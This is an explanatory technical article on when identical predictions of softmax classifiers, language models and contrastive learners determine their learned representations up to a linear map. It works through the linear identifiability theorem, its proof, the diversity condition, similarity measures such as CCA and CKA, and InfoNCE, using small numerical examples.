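# When do similar predictions imply similar representations? Identifiability in classification, contrastive learning and multi-task learning

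## What does it mean for predictions to determine a representation?

A neural network that predicts labels first turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the prediction from that list. Identifiability theory, which developed in statistics and econometrics, is about how far a system's observable behaviour determines the hidden parts that produce it. For neural networks, the question is whether two networks that make the same predictions, giving every label the same probability on every input, also represent the inputs in the same way.

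The question matters in practice because researchers inspect representations to see what a network has learned from its data, and engineers reuse them for new tasks. Both rely on representations that the training objective doesn't directly specify. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) describe a desirable representation as one that is approximately the same each time the network is trained, whatever the random starting point.

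### A network in two parts

Most of the theory concerns one family of models, built from two functions. The embedding function f takes an input x to a vector f(x) of m numbers, the embedding, and all the hidden layers of the network belong to it. The unembedding function g attaches a vector g(y), also of m numbers, to each of the k possible labels. The inner product f(x)·g(y), which one gets by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up, is the logit of label y. A function called the softmax then turns the k logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

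p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all k labels y′.

An ordinary image classifier has this form, with the weights of its last layer as the unembeddings. A language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) also has this form, with the text so far as x. Roeder and colleagues also include contrastive predictive coding in the family. In this method, the network picks the correct image patch from a set of candidates, so y is a patch rather than a class.

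In an example with m = 2, the labels cat, dog and car have unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A photograph with embedding (2, 1) has logits 2, 1 and −3. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, so the probabilities are 72.7% for cat, 26.8% for dog and 0.5% for car.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label, averaged over the data. The loss on the photograph is 0.32 if it shows a cat and 5.32 if it shows a car.

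Comparing the predictions of two models requires a different quantity, most commonly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the model above and Q has the same unembeddings but gives the photograph the embedding (1, 0), then Q's probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The KL divergence from P to Q is the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, averaged over the labels with P's probabilities as weights. (Over a whole data set, it is also averaged over the inputs.) Here it is 0.075, and with the roles reversed it is 0.18. The two values differ because the car label has almost no weight under P's probabilities and considerably more under Q's. A large disagreement about a label to which P gives a very low probability can therefore add very little to the KL divergence from P to Q.

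If labels follow P's probabilities, Q's expected loss on this photograph is 0.685 and P's is 0.610. The difference, 0.075, is the KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to show that training on labels drawn from a model in the family amounts, in expectation, to minimising the KL divergence from that model.

### What the predictions leave open

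Predictions cannot determine a representation completely. If we double every f(x) and halve every g(y), the photograph's embedding becomes (4, 2) and the cat label's unembedding becomes (0.5, 0), but their inner product is still 2. Every other logit is also unchanged, so all the probabilities stay the same.

More generally, we can multiply every embedding by an invertible m × m matrix A and every unembedding by the transpose of A's inverse. The two matrices cancel in the inner product, so the logits don't change. A can rotate the space of embeddings, shear it, or stretch one coordinate while shrinking another. We can also add the same vector to all the unembeddings. This shifts every logit for a given input by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax.

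A representation is identifiable up to a class of maps if, whenever two models have the same predictive distribution, some map in the class turns one model's representation into the other's. Identifiability up to a smaller class is a stronger claim. For example, identifiability up to rotations would fix all distances between embeddings, while identifiability up to invertible linear maps fixes much less. For the softmax family, the class must contain at least the invertible linear maps, since these can be applied without changing the predictions. The linear identifiability theorem shows that no other maps are needed if the embeddings and unembeddings are sufficiently varied.

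This definition is looser than the classical one in statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter values always yield different distributions. Neural networks fail the classical test. Roeder and colleagues give the standard example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections. The swap changes the list of weights, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing that function. The representation f(x) also stays the same for every x, so the theory compares the functions f and g, and two networks can count as equivalent even if their weights have nothing in common or their architectures differ.

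### Equal accuracy, equal loss and equal distributions

"The two models make similar predictions" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest is equal accuracy, meaning that the models' most probable labels are correct equally often. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish hard predictions (the top label alone) from soft predictions (the full set of scores). Accuracy depends only on hard predictions. P and Q both label the photograph "cat", and if their top labels also match on every other input, they have the same accuracy, even though Q gives "car" about eighteen times the probability that P does for the photograph. Equally accurate classifiers can also differ in their top labels. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and never err on the same input, they disagree on one input in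 five.

Loss depends on the predicted probabilities, but two models can have the same loss and different predictions because loss is averaged over examples. Suppose one model gives the true label 90% on one photograph and 50% on another, and a second model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.40. The loss on a labelled example also doesn't depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reports two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them.

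Equal loss implies equal predictions only at the minimum. If the labels come from a distribution that the family can express, a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the KL divergence from that distribution to the model. Two models that reach the minimum therefore have the same predictive distribution on inputs that the data can contain. Just above the minimum, we know only that each model is close to the true distribution in KL, which constrains the embeddings surprisingly little.

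Nearly equal predictive distributions are a stronger form of agreement than nearly equal losses, but "nearly equal distributions" has no definite meaning until one picks a distance, and two models can be close by one distance and far apart by another. The linear identifiability theorem assumes exactly equal distributions, with the same probability for every label on every input. A test set cannot establish this. Klabunde and colleagues warn that models may agree closely on a set of inputs only because those inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. Separately trained networks will almost never agree exactly, as Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper, so the theorem describes an idealised case that real networks can at best approach.

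### Consistent representations and correct ones

If training does reach the optimum, we might hope for two different things from the resulting representation. Much of the literature uses "identifiable" for both, but *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them.

Statistical identifiability is consistency between training runs. A representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, with embedding functions f and f′, some map h in the class gives f(x) = h(f′(x)). Nelson and colleagues also allow f(x) and h(f′(x)) to differ by up to an error tolerance ε.

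Structural identifiability also requires the representation to recover the hidden factors u(x) that are assumed to have generated each input. It holds if, at every optimum, some map in the class turns f(x) into u(x). For example, in a data set of pictures that each show a white square, the hidden factors could be the square's position and size. If every training run arrives at the same two numbers up to a linear map, the representation is statistically identifiable up to linear maps. But those two numbers might be nonlinear functions of position and size, and then no linear map recovers the factors. A more familiar example from the paper is fitting a straight line by least squares to data that follow a curve. With enough data, everyone gets the same slope, even though a straight line is the wrong model for the data.

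Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two runs that both match u(x) must match each other. The converse does not hold. Nelson and colleagues trace the statistical notion to the textbook definition of an identifiable parameter, and the structural notion to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether observed data could have come from only one structure within a model.

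The softmax results belong on the statistical side. They assume that two models make equal predictions, not that both are optimal, so applying them to optimal models requires showing that every optimum yields the same predictive distribution. Nelson and colleagues show that this holds if the network is flexible enough, the unembeddings are varied enough, and every label has a positive probability on almost every input. The last condition seems plausible for text, where nearly any token might come next, but less so for images, where a photograph may certainly be of a cat. On such a photograph, a model that already ranks "cat" first can always lower its loss a little by lengthening the embedding, so no optimum exists.

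### How similar are two representations?

Real networks never match exactly, so researchers need a score for how close two representations are. Many such scores exist, and they differ mainly in which changes to a representation do not affect the score.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two networks' embeddings of the same n inputs. It finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until there are m correlations. The mean CCA is the average of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change it, because the same sums can still be formed with different weights. If the two representations are linearly related, the mean CCA is 1.

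Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks relate the same inputs to each other. To compute linear CKA on n inputs, one subtracts each network's average embedding from its embeddings, then fills an n × n table for each network with the inner products between every two embeddings. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the embeddings leaves the score unchanged. Other linear maps generally change it, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicated or redundant features can too.

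Nearest-neighbour overlap discards even more of the geometry. For each input, it measures the share of its s nearest neighbours in one network's embedding space that are also among its s nearest neighbours in the other's. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the expected share for unrelated representations is s/(n − 1).

A small example with four inputs shows how far these scores can diverge. The inputs have the embeddings (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). If we multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by 4 and divide the second coordinate of every unembedding by 4, all predictions stay the same. But the nearest neighbours change. The input at (2, 1) starts with its nearest neighbour at (2, −1). After the rescaling, it is at (2, 4) and its nearest neighbour is at (−2, 4). The other three inputs change neighbours in the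 same way.

| Measure | Unchanged under | Score, original against stretched embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | all invertible linear maps | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 0.47 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, s = 1 | rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 0 |

Whether these two representations are "the same" depends on the measure. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly the changes that leave the predictions unchanged. This seems right for the question of what predictions determine, and it favors using mean CCA. A CKA of 0.47 between two models with identical predictions is not evidence against the linear identifiability theorem. If anything, mean CCA is slightly too lenient, because one can compute it from the embeddings alone, while equal predictions also require the unembeddings to change in the matching way.

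Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA to the field, disagree that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. They grant that the next layer can undo such a map by adjusting its weights, but object that the map affects training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and these directions are similar across networks with different random initializations. A measure that ignores how much the data vary in each direction misses this similarity. They also prove that if a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, so mean CCA is informative only with many more inputs than dimensions.

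Whether trained networks appear to converge can depend on how similarity is measured. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow. Gröger and colleagues recalculated the evidence after correcting each score for chance similarity, which they estimated by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks. Most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared, but nearest-neighbour overlap still showed significant agreement.

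Researchers often care less about the whole representation than about reading one property from it, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. To test whether they can, they freeze the network, collect embeddings of inputs for which they know the property, and train a linear probe. This means fitting a vector w and a number b so that w·f(x) + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe is highly accurate on new inputs, the property is linearly readable from the embedding. It remains so after any invertible linear map, because a matching change to w restores every score, although a probe trained with a penalty on large weights may do somewhat better or worse if the map stretches the embedding. Successful probes on two networks are only weak evidence that a linear map relates their embeddings. A probe for "animal" tests a single direction out of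 m, so it can succeed on both networks even when no such map exists.

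## When do identical predictions force a classifier's embeddings to match?

If two classifiers' predicted probabilities match for every label and input, and their embeddings and unembeddings are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one classifier's embeddings into the other's. Roeder and colleagues proved this linear identifiability theorem for the whole softmax family.

To state it exactly, take two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) with the same k labels and the same dimension m. Pick any label y₀ as a reference, and write g̃(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀). Suppose the first model satisfies the diversity condition, which has two halves. The embeddings f(x), taken over all inputs, must span all m dimensions, meaning that one can build every vector of m numbers by scaling and adding them. The differences g̃(y), taken over all labels, must do the same. If p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every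 x and y, then there is an invertible m × m matrix A such that, for every x and y,

f(x) = A f′(x) and g̃(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g̃′(y).

The theorem is strong because the same matrix A must relate the two models' embeddings for every input. If each input could have its own matrix, the claim would be trivial, because for any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix maps one to the other. In a model with 768-dimensional embeddings, A contains 589,824 numbers, which are enough to compute the first model's embedding of any input from the second's.

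### The proof

The proof takes four short steps.

1. Divide the probability of a label y by the probability of the reference label y₀. Both probabilities have the same normaliser, the sum over all k labels, so it cancels. This leaves exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)). The two models agree on all probabilities, so they agree on this ratio too.

2. Take logarithms. The exponentials disappear, and f(x)·g̃(y) = f′(x)·g̃′(y) for every input and label.

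3. Stack m of these equations. By the diversity condition we can choose m labels whose differences g̃(y) are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. Let L be the m × m matrix with these differences as its columns, and let L′ be the matrix for the second model with the same labels in the same order. Then Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

4. Invert. The columns of L are independent, so Lᵀ has an inverse, and f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x). The matrix A is (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ. It contains only unembeddings and no x, which is why it is the same for every input.

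We still need to show that A is invertible. By the first half of the diversity condition, the f(x) span all m dimensions. Every f(x) equals A f′(x), so the range of A is the whole m-dimensional space, and since A is square, it is invertible. To relate the unembeddings, we substitute f(x) = A f′(x) into the equation of step 2, which gives f′(x)·(Aᵀ g̃(y) − g̃′(y)) = 0 for every x. The f′(x) also span all m dimensions, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and therefore g̃′(y) = Aᵀ g̃(y).

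Roeder and colleagues assumed that L and L′ are both invertible. Later versions of the theorem, including the one that Nielsen and colleagues (2026) use, need the condition for only one of the two models, since the other then satisfies it too. In these versions, the second relation is between differences of unembeddings, which don't change when the same vector is added to every unembedding.

This argument relies on the form of the output layer, not on f being a neural network or on how f was trained. The logarithm of each probability ratio is a linear function of f(x), however nonlinear f itself is. Under the diversity condition, solving m such equations gives f(x) as a linear function of m log-ratios, so an embedding contains no information that isn't also in the model's exact predictions. The choice of A only changes the coordinates in which the embedding expresses that information.

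Many classifiers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each label's logit. Roeder and colleagues handle this by appending a constant 1 to every embedding and each label's bias to its unembedding. If we keep the bias separate and repeat the four steps, each log-ratio gains a constant, and the result is f(x) = A f′(x) + c for some fixed vector c. This shift doesn't affect mean CCA, since adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

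### An example with three labels

Two models have m = 2, k = 3 and the labels ship, horse and deer. Model one has the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gives a photograph the embedding (2, 1), so its logits are 0, 2 and 1. Model two has the unembeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) and gives the same photograph the embedding (1, 0), which produces the same logits. Both models therefore assign the labels probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

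With ship as the reference label, L has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is the identity matrix. L′ has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). Since (Lᵀ)⁻¹ is also the identity, A equals L′ᵀ, whose rows are (2, 0) and (1, 1). If model two's embedding of an input is (a, b), model one's must be (2a, a + b). For the photograph, A maps model two's embedding (1, 0) to model one's embedding (2, 1), as it should.

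Suppose model two gives a second photograph the embedding (0, 1). By the theorem, model one must give it (2 × 0, 0 + 1), which is also (0, 1). Both models then produce the logits 0, 0 and 1, and the probabilities 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. Any other embedding in model one would change the probability of at least one label.

Model one's embedding, (2, 1), is the list of log-ratios against "ship", since the logarithm of 0.67/0.09 is about 2 and the logarithm of 0.24/0.09 is about 1. Model two's embedding expresses the same two numbers in skewed coordinates.

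A fourth label shows why the embeddings must vary as well. Suppose model one's unembedding for "frog" is (1, 1). By the theorem, model two's must be Aᵀ(1, 1) = (3, 1). If it were (3, 2) instead, the first photograph's "frog" logit would still be 3, because (1, 0)·(3, 2) = (1, 0)·(3, 1) = 3, but the second photograph's would be 2 instead of 1. If every input had an embedding along the same line as the first photograph's, the second coordinate of model two's "frog" vector could be anything without changing the predictions.

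### Where the theorem came from

The idea behind the proof comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for recovering hidden sources from their mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones that each record all the speakers. The sources can be recovered under known conditions when the mixing is linear, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that assuming the sources are independent isn't enough when the mixing is nonlinear, because many different sets of independent sources fit the data equally well.

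From 2016, Hyvärinen and coworkers got around this problem by observing a further variable that affects the sources. The sources then need to be independent only given the value of this auxiliary variable. Roeder and colleagues identify a 2018 theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner as the closest precursor to their own. It shows that a certain binary classifier learns the true sources up to a linear map and a shift. That theorem assumes an invertible mixing function and true sources to recover, so it is a result about structural identifiability. Roeder and colleagues dropped both assumptions and compared two models only with each other. Their conclusion is weaker, but it applies to language models, where nobody knows what the true sources would be.

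The nearest forerunner is by Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, a paper whose title abbreviates "identifiable conditional energy-based deep models". Their model has the same inner product but gives the probability of an input for a given label, rather than of a label for a given input:

p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y).

Here Z(y) is a normaliser that sums over all possible inputs. If we follow the same four steps, the normalisers of two labels don't cancel, because Z(y) differs from Z(y₀). But neither depends on x, so they only add a constant to each equation, which gives f(x) = A f′(x) + c. Khemakhem and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Their theorem requires m + 1 values of y whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) form an invertible matrix, which is the same as the unembedding half of the diversity condition.

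It also requires f to be differentiable with a full-rank Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. That makes sense for images, where a pixel can change slightly, but not for text. Roeder and colleagues' version needs no derivatives, so it covers discrete inputs such as sentences.

### How many labels does the diversity condition need?

The condition applies to the differences between the reference label's unembedding and each of the others, rather than to the unembeddings themselves. With k labels there are k − 1 such differences, so they can span m dimensions only if k is at least m + 1.

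*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that having m + 1 labels isn't sufficient. Three labels have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors span the plane, but subtracting the first from the other two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. The first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to all three logits, so it cancels in the softmax. A second model can therefore keep the same unembeddings, add a cosine wave to the first coordinate of every embedding, and make the same predictions, even though no linear map relates the two sets of embeddings.

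Two classes in two dimensions fail for the simpler reason that there are too few labels. Let "cat" have the unembedding (1, 0) and "dog" (−1, 0). The second coordinate of the embedding never affects a logit. Suppose two classifiers share these unembeddings and embed three photographs as follows:

| Photograph | Classifier A | Classifier B | Probability of "cat" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 88% |
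| Second | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | 50% |
| Third | (1, 1) | (1, 7) | 88% |

In classifier A, the third embedding is the sum of the other two. Linear maps preserve sums, so if a linear map took A's embeddings to B's, the third embedding in B would be (1, 5) + (0, −2) = (1, 3). It is (1, 7), so no such map exists. The second coordinate could encode the photograph's brightness in one classifier and the time of day in the other, and we couldn't tell from the predictions.

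Training with the cross-entropy loss does little to determine the parts of an embedding that the predictions leave open. The gradient of the loss with respect to f(x) is a weighted sum of differences between unembeddings, so at any step of training it has no component in a direction where moving f(x) wouldn't change the predictions. The embedding's component in such a direction comes from the network's random starting weights, or is a side effect of weight updates driven by the gradient in other directions.

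Roeder and colleagues regard the diversity condition as mild. If at least m + 1 unembeddings are drawn at random, their differences span all m dimensions with probability one, and Roeder and colleagues argue that this still holds when unembeddings are initialised at random and then changed by many small updates. The argument is sound about exact failure to span, but it doesn't exclude differences that span all m dimensions while barely extending into some of them. This makes no difference when predictions are exactly equal, but when they are only close, a small difference in log-ratios can then mean a large difference in embeddings. The argument also doesn't apply when k is too small.

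Whether k is large enough depends on the kind of model. The smallest GPT-2 language model has embeddings of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The probabilities of only 769 suitably chosen tokens would determine its embeddings up to a linear map. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) list GPT-3, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B as other language models with more than enough tokens.

The linear identifiability theorem doesn't apply to an image classifier with 10 classes and 512-dimensional embeddings. Its 10 unembeddings have at most 9 independent differences, so at least 503 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on its predictions. This is a serious gap, since small image classifiers are among the networks that researchers compare most often. To test the theorem on classifiers, researchers have to narrow the last hidden layer. Roeder and colleagues used two dimensions for 18 classes in a simulation,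 and Nielsen and colleagues used 50 dimensions for photographs in 100 classes.

### What survives when the condition fails

Marconato and colleagues proved a more general theorem that covers models that fail the diversity condition and allows the two models to have embeddings of different dimensions. They stated it for next-token predictors, but the proof uses only the softmax form. They separate the part of each embedding that affects the predictions from the part that doesn't.

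When the embeddings span all m dimensions, the part of f(x) that affects the predictions is its projection onto the space spanned by the differences between unembeddings. The remainder is perpendicular to every difference, so it adds zero to every log-ratio. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the first coordinate is the projection and the second is the remainder.

The embeddings may also span only a subspace. Let F be the space that the embeddings span and G the space that the differences between unembeddings span. Marconato and colleagues project G onto F to get one subspace, here called S, and F onto G to get another, here called T. They show that f(x)·g̃(y) doesn't change if we replace f(x) by its projection onto S and g̃(y) by its projection onto T. For instance, if F is the plane of the first and second of three coordinates and G is the plane of the first and third, then S and T are both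 the first coordinate axis, and neither the second coordinate of the embeddings nor the third coordinate of the unembeddings affects f(x)·g̃(y).

S and T always have the same dimension, which the paper calls the effective complexity of the model. Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they meet the following requirements:

- They have the same effective complexity.
- An invertible linear map turns one model's projected embeddings into the other's.
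- A second invertible linear map does the same for the projected differences between unembeddings, and the two maps fit together so that all inner products agree.

Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same labels make identical predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. The proof begins with the same ratio and logarithm. The matrix L may no longer be invertible, so they use a pseudo-inverse, which recovers as much of f(x) as the equations determine and sets the rest to zero. When the diversity condition holds and the dimensions are equal, S and T are the whole space and the theorem reduces to that of Roeder and colleagues.

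This makes models of different sizes comparable. Suppose a third classifier has one-dimensional embeddings, with unembeddings of 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog". If it embeds the three photographs as 2, 0 and 2, it gives them the same probabilities as classifiers A and B do. All three classifiers have an effective complexity of 1, and doubling the first coordinate of an embedding from A or B gives the third classifier's embedding.

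Effective complexity depends only on the predictions. It is the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) of a table of the log-ratios with a row for each input and a column for each label. The effective complexity of a 10-class classifier can't exceed 9, however wide its last hidden layer is.

Identical predictions don't determine the component of the embedding perpendicular to every difference between unembeddings, which can be any function of the input. Suppose two 512-dimensional classifiers with 10 classes have identical predictions but nothing in common in the 503 dimensions that don't affect those predictions. Nine of their canonical correlations would be 1 and the rest would be 0, so the mean CCA would be 9/512, or about 0.02. Projecting each classifier's embeddings onto the span of its own unembedding differences before comparing them would raise the score to 1. A low similarity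 score between two such classifiers may therefore come entirely from parts of the embeddings that don't affect their predictions.

The theorem doesn't limit how large the idle component can be, but Marconato and colleagues suspect that it is small in language models. Their evidence is indirect. Researchers often plot language-model vectors along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and find orderly geometric patterns. A large idle component would dominate these plots and hide the patterns. Marconato and colleagues also suggest a simple reason the component could be absent: language models have so many tokens that the diversity condition may hold. This gives no reason to expect a small idle component in image classifiers with few classes.

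### What a linear map leaves open

Even when the diversity condition holds, an unknown linear map changes much of what people measure in an embedding. The two photographs in the three-label example show how much these measurements can change while every prediction stays the same.

| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the first photograph | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Embedding of the second photograph | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
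| Distance between them | 2 | 1.41 |
| Angle between them | 63° | 90° |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0 |

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is a common measure of how alike two inputs are. The photographs seem moderately alike in model one and unrelated in model two. Unless two embeddings lie on the same line through the origin, an invertible map can give them any angle strictly between 0° and 180°. So we can't tell from predictions alone whether two particular inputs should count as similar by this measure.

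Identical predictions don't determine the individual coordinates either. The second coordinate is the same for both photographs in model one but differs between them in model two. A researcher trying to work out what that coordinate stands for would reach different conclusions from the two models, even though they behave identically.

A linear map does preserve anything defined by straight lines and flat surfaces. If one embedding lies halfway between two others in one model, it also does in the other. Linear separability also survives, since a linear probe with the vector w on the first model gives the same scores as one with Aᵀw on the second. In the example, the rule "the first coordinate exceeds 1" picks out the first photograph in model one, and "twice the first coordinate exceeds 1" picks it out in model two. The margin can differ, however. The photograph's distance from the boundary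 is 1 in model one and 0.5 in model two. Which other linear properties the models must share is a larger question, which matters most for interpretability.

Whether the remaining freedom is harmful depends on how the embedding will be used. Khemakhem and colleagues think linear identifiability may be enough for training another classifier, since a classifier can learn boundaries in any coordinates. They give a method for discovering causes and effects as an example where it is not enough. The method tests whether observed variables are independent of the hidden noise variables that a network has recovered. This independence holds only for the true noise variables, so the method fails if the network has recovered an unknown mixture of them.

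Khemakhem and colleagues remove most of the freedom by adding constraints to their model, such as making f non-negative. If the embeddings fill the whole region in which no coordinate is negative, then A has to map that region onto itself. A rotation would move some of the vectors out of it. The only maps that remain reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number, so each coordinate in one model matches a single coordinate in the other. Khemakhem and colleagues call this strong identifiability. A trained classifier's embeddings can be non-negative without filling the region, and then this result doesn't apply.

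### Last layer, every input, exact equality

The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, because the proof uses only f(x) and g(y). Two networks can compute the same f through different intermediate steps, so their earlier hidden representations need not be linearly related. Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of different versions of GPT-2 are more similar in the last layer than in earlier ones.

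The theorem also assumes equal predictions on every input, but its proof applies to each input separately, because each equation concerns a single x and A depends only on the unembeddings. If two models agree on a set of photographs whose embeddings span all m dimensions, then one linear map relates the two models' embeddings across the whole set. The map gives the wrong embedding for any photograph on which the predictions differ, so agreement on ordinary photographs does not imply that the map works for unusual ones.

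Both models must also have the same labels, so two language models with different vocabularies don't qualify. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their theorem holds for the tokens the vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities, but they haven't proved it.

Exact equality is the most demanding assumption. Even reaching the lowest possible loss guarantees it only if both models can express the true distribution of labels, and Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that language models can. The first is that a fixed m limits which distributions a model can express, and perhaps no finite m is enough. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that their own model can approximate a very broad class of distributions arbitrarily closely if m is large enough, but this doesn't show that it can express them exactly. The second reason is that some sequences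 of words never occur in real text, and no model in the family can match their probability of exactly zero because a softmax gives every token a positive probability.

Because the second step takes a logarithm, a tiny difference in predictions can mean a large difference in embeddings. Suppose two models both use model one's unembeddings and agree on a photograph, except that one gives "deer" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion. No probability differs by more than 0.000001, and no ordinary test of the predictions would detect the difference. But the log-ratio of "deer" to "ship" differs by 13.8, and so does the second coordinate of the embedding.

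## What does contrastive learning determine about a representation?

Most image data sets have far fewer classes than an embedding has dimensions, so the linear identifiability theorem doesn't cover ordinary classifiers trained on them. Contrastive learning avoids this limit by making a prediction task out of unlabelled data. The network receives an input x and a set of candidates, and must pick the one that belongs with x. This match could be another crop of the same photograph, the next frame of a video, or a photograph's caption. The other candidates are random samples from the rest of the data.

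The most common loss for this task is InfoNCE, short for "information noise-contrastive estimation". If S is the set of candidates and y⁺ is the match, the loss on one input is

−log [ exp(f(x)·g(y⁺)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)) ], where the sum runs over all candidates y′ in S.

The inner product f(x)·g(y) is now a score for how well x and y match. Many implementations use the same network for f and g, scale all embeddings to length one, and divide every score by a constant τ, called the temperature.

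Suppose there are three candidates, and the match scores 3 while the others score 1 and 0. The softmax gives the match a probability of 84%, and the loss is 0.17. If the network gave every input the same embedding, all three scores would be equal and the loss would be 1.10. The non-matching candidates therefore keep the representation from collapsing to a single point.

### The optimal score

Suppose that matches for x follow the distribution p(y | x) and non-matches follow the overall distribution p(y). The scores that minimise this loss depend on the probability that each candidate yᵢ is the match, given x and the candidates in random order.

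If yᵢ is the match, the probability of drawing these candidates is p(yᵢ | x) times the product of p(yⱼ) over the other candidates. We divide this by the product of p(yⱼ) over all candidates, which is the same whichever one is the match. This leaves the ratio p(yᵢ | x)/p(yᵢ). Every position is equally likely to hold the match, so by Bayes' rule the probability that yᵢ is the match is its ratio divided by the sum of all the candidates' ratios.

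InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for this guessing task, so it is lowest when the softmax produces exactly these probabilities. The scores of any two candidates must then differ by the difference between the logarithms of their ratios, which means that

f(x)·g(y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + c(x).

The term c(x) can be any function of x alone, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the softmax.

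For example, suppose that 10% of all captions in a data set are "a dog" and 2% are "a park", while for one photograph the probabilities of these captions are 80% and 4%. Dividing each caption's probability for the photograph by its overall frequency gives ratios of 8 and 2. When these are the two candidates, the optimal contrastive model therefore gives "a dog" a probability of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A classifier choosing between the same two captions would give it 80/(80 + 4), or about 95%. The contrastive model's probability is lower because it corrects for how common "a dog" is as a caption. The model's scores for the two captions could be 2.08 and 0.69, or 7.08 and 5.69, or any other pair with the same difference.

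A network can reach this optimum only if some choice of c(x) makes the right-hand side an inner product of two m-dimensional vectors. If m is too small for that, the best model in the family can only approximate the optimum.

### A softmax over sampled candidates

InfoNCE is the classifier's loss, computed over a new random set of candidates each time instead of the same k labels. Roeder and colleagues cover both cases by treating the candidate set as part of the data. The normaliser cancels as before, so the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates is exp(f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′))), whatever else is in the set. If two contrastive models make identical predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, an invertible linear map relates their embeddings.

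The m independent differences used in the proof can come from different candidate sets, even if each set contains only two candidates. A 128-dimensional embedding requires 128 such differences, and a data set of a million photographs contains far more pairs than that. But the same pairs must be available for different inputs. If all the candidates for a photograph came from that photograph, the proof could give a different matrix for each photograph.

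A large supply of candidates isn't enough if the task treats many of them alike. In supervised contrastive learning, the match for a photograph is any other photograph of the same class. The ratio p(y | x)/p(y) then depends only on the class of y, so if the embeddings span all m dimensions, all candidates from one class have the same unembedding at the optimum. With ten classes, a million candidates yield only nine independent differences. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, trained pairs of networks this way on photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Using as many leading canonical correlations as there were classes, they found that the two networks' embeddings became more linearly related as the embeddings of photographs from the same class moved closer together.

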